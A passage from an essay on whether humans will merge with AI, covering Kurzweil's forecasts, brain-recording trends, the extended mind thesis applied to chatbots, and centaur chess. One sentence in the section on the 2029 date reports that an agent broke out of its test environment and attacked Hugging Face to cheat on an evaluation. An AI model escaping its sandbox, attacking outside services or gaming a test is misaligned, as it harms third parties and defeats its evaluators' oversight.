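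Kurzweil argues that the epochs belong to one accelerating process by plotting milestones such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, writing and the personal computer. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily toward the present, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. Anticipating the objection that he chose the milestones to suit his theory, he shows that 15 lists from other sources produce the same line.

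But modern people compiled those lists too, and they know the last few centuries in far more detail than the last few billion years. Anyone who picks milestones more sparsely the further back they look will get a line like this, whether or not anything sped up. The lists would also agree with one another if their compilers all shared that habit.

Extending such a trend is risky even when the data behind it are good. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later applied it to thought as well, and expected progress to approach infinity by 2025 at the latest. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) extended a trend backward. They estimated that the complexity of genomes had doubled about every 376 million years, which put the origin of life,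 at a single pair of DNA letters, 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They concluded that life began somewhere else, but it is at least as plausible that the trend did not hold that far back.

Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think a transformation by AI is likely from those who think it is bound to happen. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the first group, because he says the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Kurzweil belongs to the second group, because he writes of the singularity as humanity's destiny. Fisher and Severini object that he has turned a reflection on computer hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. Someone can accept the hardware trend without accepting the purpose, but would then need a separate argument that humans and computers will merge.

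### Robots in the bloodstream

Kurzweil proposes that the merger would happen through nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which would travel through the brain's capillaries by the billion. In 2001 he expected the technology to be viable by 2030 and thought one important use would be to scan the brain from inside, so that engineers could copy its design. Nanobots would also exchange signals with neurons, create virtual reality within the nervous system and add machine intelligence to the brain's own.

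He then argues that the biological part of a person's intelligence stays about the same size while the machine part at least doubles every year. At that rate, if the machine part began at 1 percent of the brain's capacity, it would pass the brain within seven years and be more than a thousand times larger within 17.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil puts much of the machine part of the merged mind in the cloud, that is, on remote computers. Publishers Weekly quotes his plan to extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with "layers of virtual neurons" there. He told Science Friday that this would feel the same as thinking does now, except that thoughts would appear without the wait of typing into a phone. He still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

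The size of the promised gain has been less stable. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as forecasting a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, whereas a review posted as *New Book* quotes the 2024 book as saying "millions-fold". The forecast probably doesn't rest on a close calculation, since it shrank by a factor of hundreds while its date stayed the same.

### Vinge's easier road

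Eight years before Kurzweil's essay, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that a singularity was coming, and he relied much less on cosmology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a computer, a large network, biology, or interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. He called the route through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely much easier than AI alone.

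Vernor Vinge argued that adding to a working human mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building another, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He believed that amplification was already happening, mostly unrecognized, every time people got better access to information. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

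This was a reasonable bet in 1993, but AI developers got around the obstacle he had in mind. They trained programs on huge quantities of text and got systems that converse and write software, without first working out how human minds do it. The human mind also has a disadvantage as a starting point, because nobody designed it to take additions.

Vinge recognized how hard it would be to link computers directly to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that learning might make up for imprecise placement of the connection. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with "exquisite precision". Adding a fast connection to the brain's existing paths would be much harder still. His best suggestion, which would not help anyone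 who is already an adult, was to have the electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, starting with experiments on animal embryos.

He was more confident that the singularity itself would come, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans one ensures that someone else gets it first. The argument is strong, but it predicts only that people will build whatever gives the greatest advantage. Competition favors merging if a machine works better with a person attached, and favors leaving the person out if the person slows it down.

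Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safe way to reach the singularity, but admitted that he could no longer say so. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also have an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) still included amplification as one of several possible paths.

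### Brooks removes the losing side

In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who then directed MIT's AI laboratory, answered fears of a robot takeover by arguing that people would adopt the same technology in their own bodies. By the time machines were capable enough to be a threat, he argued, no purely biological humans would be left for them to displace. The merged people should even stay a step ahead of the machines, since they would have whatever the machines had as well as their own biology.

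Brooks's argument works only if surgeons can put roughly the same technology into people as engineers can put into robots, at roughly the same time. An engineer can replace a robot's processor in an afternoon and discard the old one, but a person may need an operation to get an upgrade, and the new part has to work with the existing brain.

### The argument from symbiosis

In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes AI as a "major evolutionary transition". The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used this term for the few occasions on which life reorganized itself at a higher level. They identified three features of such a transition. Things that used to reproduce independently join into a larger whole and can afterward reproduce only as part of it, the parts divide the labor,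 and the whole gains new ways to store and pass on information, as human societies did with language.

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Agüera y Arcas sees the Industrial Revolution as a similar event, in which people formed a symbiosis with coal-burning engines, and the extra energy fed a population that could not have existed otherwise. People later came to depend on electricity too. He imagines a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronic equipment across the United States. The country would have coped in 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, but a century later the loss would cut off water, transport and food and cause mass death.

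He thinks AI continues this series, because machines now do some of the modeling and reasoning that only brains used to do. On this view, people merge with machines as a society, without needing implants. A city dweller who can't grow food or repair a pump is already part of something larger, as a cell is part of a body.

The damage an electromagnetic pulse would cause is good evidence that society as a whole depends on electronics. The first of the three marks is harder to find in AI. People still have children without its help, and a society that lost its language models tomorrow would be poorer but would survive. The dependence could deepen, as it did with electricity, but we can't infer that from the earlier transitions.

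Agüera y Arcas's argument makes some kind of union look natural, but it does not settle the terms. Symbiosis does not guarantee that every partner does well. The bacteria that became mitochondria, for example, can no longer live on their own. But he points out that complex cells did not replace bacteria in general, so an older form of life can carry on beside the new one. In Antikythera's *No Perfect Heroes or Villains*, he writes that the tendency of simple things to combine "does not imply techno-determinism", and that some of the possible symbioses could include human extinction.

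### Do faster computers bring a closer union?

The merger that Kurzweil and Brooks expect depends on the link between brain and machine improving along with the machine. Kurzweil believed it would, and wrote in 2005 that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year.

Researchers have long measured progress in brain scanning partly by how many neurons they can record at once. For wired electrodes, *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) reports that this number had doubled every seven years since the 1950s, reaching hundreds of neurons. Stevenson and Kording calculated a similar doubling time of 7.4 years in 2011 and predicted that the trend would continue. Urai and colleagues confirmed in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) that it had.

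The number of neurons researchers can record has grown faster with newer methods. In calcium imaging, for example, researchers make active neurons light up and record them optically. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that in recordings made after 1990, the number of neurons doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging.

Over the 21 years between Kurzweil's 2024 book and 2045, these doubling times would produce very different amounts of growth. The last column below shows how long each rate would take to get from 1,000 neurons, an arbitrary starting point, to the 100 billion that Kurzweil counts in a human brain.

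| Doubling time | Growth over 21 years | Time from 1,000 to 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Kurzweil's rate for brain scanning) | about 2 million times | 27 years |
| 1.6 years (imaging since 1990) | about 9,000 times | 43 years |
| 5.2 years (electrodes since 1990) | about 16 times | 138 years |
| 7 years (electrodes since the 1950s) | 8 times | 186 years |

A useful link would not need every neuron, so the last column is not a forecast of when a merger could happen. It does show that the pace of progress in computing is a poor guide to the pace in other technologies. Computing grew by a factor of two million, and assuming that electrode recording of the brain had kept pace would overestimate its growth by a factor of about 250,000.

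An advocate could fairly answer that imaging is the kind of new method that Kurzweil's law predicts will arrive as an older one reaches its limits. The imaging trend is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view. But transistors did the same job as vacuum tubes in the same machines, whereas imaging has captured the individual neurons of a whole brain only in small, transparent animals such as young zebrafish. A human brain is large, opaque and enclosed in bone. Urai and colleagues judged that researchers were still orders of magnitude away from recording a sizable fraction of any mammal's brain.

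The count also overstates how much imaging records, because many imaging methods sample each neuron less often than electrodes do. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as the methods have multiplied. To account for the difference in sampling, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) multiplies the number of neurons by the method's time resolution, capped at 200 samples a second. By that measure, a microscope that samples a million neurons twice a second collects half as much as electrodes that sample 20,000 neurons 200 times a second. These figures all measure reading from the brain, and a merger would also require sending information into it.

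### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published dated forecasts for decades, so other people can check them. In 2010 he reviewed his 147 forecasts for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized independent checks of the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He broke the forecasts into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. The ratings for 2009 split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered good for ten-year forecasts. Of the 105 statements for 2019, volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as outright false.

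Many of the statements were so vague that fair-minded people could disagree about them, which helps explain why Kurzweil's grade differed from the volunteers'. Vagueness can't easily explain why the forecasts for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009. Kurzweil says people underestimate the long term, which suggests that exponential trends make the long run easier to predict than the short run. If that were true, the forecasts for 2019 should have been more accurate.

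Some of his best forecasts concern computing. The 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. At the price he quoted to Science Friday, $1,000 bought about 150 times less. But the forecast assumed simpler calculations, which he reckoned were at least 100 times cheaper, so he was not far off. He also expected computers to read and model written documents by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. Developers went on to train language models in roughly this way.

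His forecasts about bodies and brains have fared worse. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted a drug within five to ten years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, and a detailed understanding within two decades of how every region of the brain works. Neither arrived on time. These are only a few examples, but they fit the recording data: he did well where the computing curve applied directly but badly where progress depended on biology, and a merger needs advances in both computing and biology.

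### The 2029 date, seen from 2026

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI no longer looks eccentric. He recalls that experts who met at Stanford to discuss it estimated, on average, that it would take a hundred years. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Musk said much the same. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, answered that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down.

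Whether Kurzweil's forecast is early, late or right depends on what counts as general AI. Agüera y Arcas argues that AI became general when developers began training language models and using them interactively. Kurzweil's 2024 book sets a much higher standard, an AI better than all humans at every skill any human has, and no system in late 2026 meets it. Still, the forecast has three years left, and it deserves credit for coming this close when it was made in 1999.

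The 2045 date is not necessarily equally sound. TIME describes Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when humans merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces. If Altman is right that the singularity has begun, it has begun without that merger.

### Could AI build the missing link?

Electrodes have improved slowly, but advocates argue that past trends are a poor guide once AI does the engineering. Kurzweil's 2024 forecast depends on this, since he expects people to build the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". If AI shortened the time it takes for the number of recorded neurons to double from seven years to two, that number would grow about 1,400-fold in 21 years instead of eightfold.

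His favorite precedent is Moderna's COVID vaccine. He says the company used AI to sort through several billion possibilities in two days. But US regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December 2020, about 11 months after Moderna designed it, because the company first had to make it and test it on tens of thousands of people. Faster design could not have saved much more than the two days. Testing would take even longer for an implant that has to last for decades, because scarring and wear would have to be observed over many years. Doctors, regulators and patients also take time to adapt, which is the lag that worried Engelbart.

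Kurzweil expects simulated biology to shorten the wait by replacing much of the testing on people. Simulations may do this for some drugs, but for a device that joins a brain to a computer, they would have to predict how brain tissue responds over years. Researchers would need long-term data from real implants to know whether they could trust those predictions.

If it takes superhuman AI to build the interface, machines will overtake people before the two merge. By Kurzweil's dates, the merger could come 16 years later.

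## Are people who rely on computers already partly merged with them?

Some advocates think that part of the merger has already happened, without any link to the brain. They argue that people have always added tools to themselves and that computers are only the latest. Rekimoto collects several older versions of this idea. The microscopist Robert Hooke hoped in 1665 that inventions would improve hearing, smell, taste and touch as the microscope had improved sight. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan called radio an extension of the ear, and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought it more accurate to say that "tools invented man" than that man invented tools. Musk's remark that a phone makes its owner a cyborg is another version of this idea.

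These remarks are about what tools let people do. A ladder lets someone reach a roof, but nobody thinks the ladder is part of the climber. To show that a phone is part of its owner's mind, an advocate has to explain when a tool becomes part of thinking rather than an aid to it, and the best-known explanation predates the smartphone.

### Tetris and a notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about three-tenths of a second, including the time to choose the button. These figures come from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players often press the button to work out whether a shape will fit, as well as to turn it into position.

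The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably say the implant is part of how this player thinks. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. They conclude, in what is known as the parity principle, that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

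Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as mental processes, can extend outside the head. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if his brain were exactly the same.

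A natural objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum once he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could also say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way because she simply uses her memory, and they argue that Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

Clark and Chalmers accept that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone, so they are not suggesting that Otto's notebook feels anything. They were also not equally confident in the extended mind thesis, and they explain in a footnote that their names appear in order of their confidence in it.

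### When does a tool qualify?

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he finds. Finally, the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether this fourth feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing, but they think the other three clearly matter. As a tool loses these features, the case for calling its contents beliefs gradually weakens.

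Clark later defended the idea in *Memento's Revenge*, named after a film about a man who cannot form new memories and tattoos important facts on his body. He keeps the first three conditions and uses them to sort examples. A book on a shelf at home fails. Google on a phone also fails, because people don't automatically trust what a search returns. The Tetris implant passes. Other people usually fail, though Clark and Chalmers had allowed that one partner in an unusually close couple might hold some of the other's beliefs.

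A tool doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to count as part of someone's mind. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and even a few drinks would impair her memory. The tool doesn't have to be fast either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy takes longer to recall the address, but she still believes it.

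Lucy's case is relevant because Musk and other advocates of implants think the slow connection between people and computers is the obstacle to a merger. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a slow connection can be good enough if it is dependable and the person using it trusts it. A fast connection to something a person had to double-check would not make it part of her mind.

### Natural-born cyborgs

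Clark later argued that this kind of joining makes humans unusual. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, the 2003 book that gave the view its name, he claimed that we are cyborgs by nature because human brains are especially good at building outside resources into their ways of solving problems. The 1998 paper already contained much of this argument. People multiply large numbers with pen and paper and rearrange Scrabble tiles to help them find words. Children learn with language and written symbols around them, so their brains develop in ways that fit those supports.

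Clark has not generally required an outside resource to resemble the brain to count as part of the mind, though parity might suggest that it must. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes a paper he wrote with Robert Wilson, in which the inner and outer parts are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". A notebook is useful to a forgetful person because it doesn't forget as he does. Clark thinks the mind can extend to include the tool, whereas Engelbart treated a person and his tools as distinct parts of one system.

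If Clark is right, people have been merging with their tools since they began using language or the pencil. That history supports the optimists' claim that humans can merge with computers, but a merger that old can't also be the new event that saves people from superintelligence. Everyone who can write has already merged in Clark's sense, and that has not enabled anyone to keep up with a machine that thinks faster.

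### Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they attribute to Clark is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to show that a tool interacts closely with a thinker and then conclude that the tool is part of the thinker. But a thing can interact with something without being part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle.

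Adams and Aizawa argue that to decide whether the notebook belongs to Otto's mind, we need to know what kind of process counts as thinking. They propose two marks. The first is that thinking involves content that does not depend on convention. The letters in the notebook mean something because English speakers agree on what they mean, whereas patterns of activity in Inga's brain need no such agreement. The second is that thinking consists of particular kinds of causal process. Human memory follows regular patterns, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, but a notebook preserves every item equally well. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that an extended mind is logically possible but don't think that human beings have one.

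Clark answers both points. He asks us to imagine Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later. We would surely count this as memory, even though the words have their meaning by convention. So he argues that it should be enough for stored words to connect in the right way to states that have meaning of their own, and that the words in Otto's notebook do. As for causal processes, the brain uses very different ones, and Clark suspects that they differ from each other as much as from processes that pass through a notebook. He thinks it is too early to rule out a science that covers both the brain and the notebook. In a direct reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings, but also finds a couple of real disagreements.

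The accusation of a fallacy is fair against many popular claims about merging. Altman's examples of phones and feeds, for instance, show that technology influences people, but relatives also influence people without merging with them. Otto's case is harder to dismiss, because the argument depends on his notebook doing the specific job of a memory. The two sides mainly disagree about whether doing that job is enough to make the notebook part of his mind, and neither has a decisive argument. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Clark and Chalmers admit that they are recommending a use of the word "belief" because it would explain more, not reporting how everyone already uses it.

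Part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. To show that electronic devices process information differently from brains, they pointed out that brains could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while devices such as phones and personal computers could not. Computers can now do all three. They may still do them differently from brains, so the underlying point could still hold. But a machine that handles language well resembles a thinker more than a notebook does, which gives more reason to ask whether it is a second thinker instead of part of its user's mind.

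### Does a language model meet the conditions?

A teacher who keeps a chatbot open all day and consults it before most decisions easily meets the condition of regular use. An outage or an unpaid subscription would cut her off, but Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either, and Clark and Chalmers don't think occasional gaps in access matter. An interview published in Brazil by IHU Unisinos (2023) compares losing access to such information to waking in the night with a kind of brain damage.

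The teacher gets an answer within seconds, but the model composes it when she asks, and a slightly different question may produce a different answer. 53rd Street was written in Otto's notebook before he opened it, so it makes sense to say that he already believed the museum was there. If the teacher could get either of two answers depending on her wording, it is hard to say which one she believed beforehand. The idea of the extended mind fits a model better when the model retrieves something fixed, such as her own saved notes, than when it writes something new. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for the second case, called "midtended" cognition because it falls between creating something intentionally oneself and extending one's thinking into an outside resource.

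The condition of trust raises a bigger problem. Clark excluded Google because people examine what it returns, and careful chatbot users do the same. A careless user, who accepts every answer, comes closer to having merged. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that people are merging with computers and that it is good for them. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that designers should treat AI as part of its user's mind, but it also warns against "cognitive surrender", or handing over one's judgment without reflection. It recommends that systems justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These measures encourage users to think before accepting an answer, so by Clark's test they would make the system less a part of its user.

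A defender could reply that trust can be both automatic and earned. The teacher might have checked the model's French translations for a year, found them reliable and stopped checking, while still examining its answers about her pupils. The model would then be part of her mind for French and an outside source for everything else. Clark and Chalmers allow for this when they discuss relying on other people, who may meet their conditions in some areas but not others. Their example is a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favorite meals.

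A general chatbot most clearly fails the condition of past acceptance. The teacher has never considered most of what the model can tell her, and she didn't put it there. An assistant that stores what she has told it comes closer to meeting the condition, and Clark seems to have this kind of product in mind. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

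### Who else writes in the notebook?

Otto's notebook changes when he writes in it, but the company behind a chatbot can change the model for all its users at once, and they may not notice. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe the new information if someone had tampered with his notebook, and they deliberately left the question open. The answer depends on which of their conditions for belief are necessary. If Otto must have accepted the information in the past, the altered entries are not his beliefs. If the other three conditions are enough, the person who tampered with the notebook has changed what Otto believes without his knowledge.

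If a language model is part of its users' minds, an update can alter the beliefs of millions of people overnight. That would give the company far more intimate power over its users than a supplier usually has. Clark and Chalmers noticed that their view had moral consequences of this kind, and suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

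The company that provides a model also has its own interests, while Otto's notebook has none. The company might profit if its model favored certain products or kept people talking longer than they needed to. Advocates can fairly reply that brains have biases too, and did not evolve to make us happy. But no outside business can revise Inga's memory to sell her something. So it may be unwise to trust a model the way Otto reasonably trusts his notebook, even if it does the same job.

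Who decides to look something up may also matter. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a program they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When someone types a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes the reply. The researchers asked whether the model has an extended mind, with the database as its notebook. They concluded that it does not, because the app fetches the passages and the model just receives them, whereas Otto decides for himself to open his notebook.

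By the same test, the teacher who asks a chatbot a question resembles Otto. Someone who scrolls through whatever a feed shows him is more like Digital Andy, so it is doubtful that the feed is part of his mind. Gutoreva and colleagues, however, treat this kind of influence as evidence of integration. They argue that AI shapes thinking before conscious deliberation begins, by influencing what people notice, and they suggest measuring integration by how closely a person's decisions and an AI's track each other over time. But the decisions of two people who read the same newspaper will also track each other to some extent, and neither person is part of the other. The measure would detect influence, and Adams and Aizawa argue that it is a mistake to conclude from influence alone that something is part of a person's mind.

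Clark has been cautious about how much people and language models have in common. *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (Clark, 2024) argued that brains learn to predict the results of their own actions, as when someone treads on a cat's tail and gets scratched, while ChatGPT had only a "verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions. Clark said future AIs might act and learn from the results, and systems that run code and respond to the output have since gained some ability to do so. Other differences he named remain, including that people have a body to keep alive. A model can still extend someone's mind despite these differences, since even a notebook can do that without understanding anything. But the differences do suggest that the teacher and her chatbot are an unequal pair in which only the teacher has anything at stake.

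If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, a personal archive that its owner wrote, trusts and searches every day is therefore a good candidate for part of her mind, while a general chatbot whose answers she questions carefully is a poor one. People who rely on computers may be partly merged with them in this limited sense, but that depends on how they use them, not just how much.

### What reliance does to the person

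The notebook lets Otto reach the museum, but it doesn't improve his own memory. The extended mind thesis concerns what the person and the tool can do together. The optimistic account of co-evolution also predicts that the person's own abilities rise as the tools improve, as Butler supposed had happened to his ape. How well a person performs while using AI is a separate question from what she can do without it after using it for a year.

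Extending a mind doesn't have to weaken it. Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga, whose memory is fine, starts using a notebook as Otto does. They don't think her ability to remember the address is a reason to deny that the notebook extends her mind. Similarly, many people who multiply on paper could do it in their heads. The risk is that a person stops practicing the skill she delegates, or never acquires it.

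People have worried about this with many earlier tools, and Gutoreva and colleagues accept that writing and calculation usually reorganized mental work instead of reducing it. They think generative AI differs because it takes over explaining, weighing evidence and recommending what to do. Someone who uses a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while someone who asks a chatbot for a finished argument may not have to decide anything. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, similarly argue that science students may become passive if AI does the thinking for them. Both papers argue from theory and don't measure how often this happens.

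*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomized experiment in which some university students wrote essays with help from ChatGPT and others had help from a human expert. The two groups' essays were of comparable quality, but the ChatGPT group did markedly less to plan, monitor and correct their own thinking as they worked, which the experimenters called "metacognitive laziness".

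Students were randomly assigned help from ChatGPT or a human expert, so the difference is unlikely to reflect the sort of student who chooses ChatGPT. Similar essays came from different amounts of mental work, which makes a finished essay a poor guide to learning. However, doing less of something during one task doesn't show that a person has lost the ability to do it. A taxi passenger pays less attention to the route than the driver does, but may still be able to read a map. Demonstrating a loss of skill would require a later test without ChatGPT, ideally after months of use. Comparing ChatGPT with a human expert also doesn't show how either group would have differed from students who worked alone.

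The same paper describes surveys in which students who depended more on AI tended to process information less deeply. Surveys taken at a single time can't show whether the dependence or the shallower processing came first. Students who find analysis difficult may have more reason to turn to a chatbot.

But other studies it cites found small to medium improvements in higher-order thinking when AI gave students feedback over several exchanges, offered other perspectives or helped them compare options. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5, which would move an average student ahead of roughly 58 or 69 percent of the comparison group. That would be a worthwhile gain if it lasted. The paper concludes that research hasn't settled the question, and it attributes the disagreement more to differences in theory than to noisy measurement.

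The conflicting results are compatible if the effect depends on what the student still has to do. A student gets little practice when a chatbot writes her paragraph, but has more to think about when it criticizes one she wrote herself. Gutoreva and colleagues similarly blame the loss of skill on "unstructured delegation" rather than all delegation. If so, the prediction that people's own abilities will rise holds for only some uses of AI, and it can't support a general forecast about what happens as people grow closer to their computers. Much would also depend on which uses people prefer, and it is often more tempting to have a chatbot write a paragraph than criticize one.

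Professionals face a further problem, because they are often responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. According to Gutoreva and colleagues, studies of automation have found that people who rely too heavily on its recommendations become worse at noticing errors and stepping in. A proper test of a doctor who reads scans with an AI system would measure how accurately she reads them alone, before she starts using the system and again after months with it. Good results with the system on would not show whether she could still tell when it was wrong. If she could not, her trust in it would rest on checks she made when she was better at making them.

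Someone who accepts the extended mind might object to such a test. Clark and Chalmers say that removing an outside component lowers a person's performance just as removing part of the brain would. Nobody judges Inga's intelligence by what she could do without her hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, so by this reasoning nobody should judge the doctor without her software. The objection is good if the software is as dependable as a part of the brain and only the result matters. It is much weaker if a company can withdraw or alter the software, or if the doctor's job is to overrule it, because the pair's safety then depends on her unaided skill.

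The stakes are higher for children. An adult who learned to write before chatbots existed can still fall back on that skill, even if it is rusty. Clark and Chalmers observed that a child's brain develops to fit the supports around it, and took this as a reason to count those supports as part of the mind. This also means that a child who learns to reason with a chatbot always at hand might never learn to reason without one.

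## Do a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone?

The optimistic argument needs complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. A teacher who plans her lessons with a chatbot may benefit by doing better than she would alone and still do worse than the chatbot would alone.

People and computers have a long record of playing chess together. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so there is little doubt about who did better. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, overtook the best human players early in this century, so people have had about two decades to find out what they can still add.

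### Kasparov tries a partnership

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he recalls noticing that computers were good at what people were bad at, and the reverse, and wondering what would happen if the two played as partners. In 1998 he tried this in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian player Veselin Topalov, in a format he called "Advanced Chess". Each man had a PC running a chess program of his choice and access to a database of a few million games.

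The computers checked the consequences of each move the players considered, so the players could avoid blunders and concentrate on planning. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had canceled his advantage in calculation. Neither man played against a computer on its own, so the match could not show whether a person with a computer beats a computer alone. Six games is a small sample, but the result suggests that a computer partner can narrow the gap between two people by giving the weaker one some of what he lacks.

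### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed entrants any help, from software to grandmasters. Players call a team of people and computers a centaur. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, entered without human help in versions with 16 and 32 processors, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Another engine playing alone got further, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster with a lesser machine "completely outclassed" it.

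A team named ZackS won the tournament and its $10,000 first prize. The team was two friends from New Hampshire, though many followers had assumed that a grandmaster was behind it, perhaps Kasparov himself. The two introduce themselves in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Steven Cramton, 28, coached soccer and ran the snowboarding program at a school, and had a chess rating of 1685. Zackary Stephen, 24, was a database administrator with a rating of 1381. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher, and by the usual rating formula a player that far behind should expect to score about one point in 300 games. The pair used three ordinary computers.

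The players began each decision with about three candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from the moves the engines agreed on. Each player analyzed different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position, so they had some idea when to distrust it.

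In the final they met the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human colleague and computers of his own. They won 2.5–1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). For the third game they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games, and because each move earned a few extra seconds, they had more time on the clock by move 16 than at the start. On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move. They instead moved the queen to force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the center. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but they went on to win.

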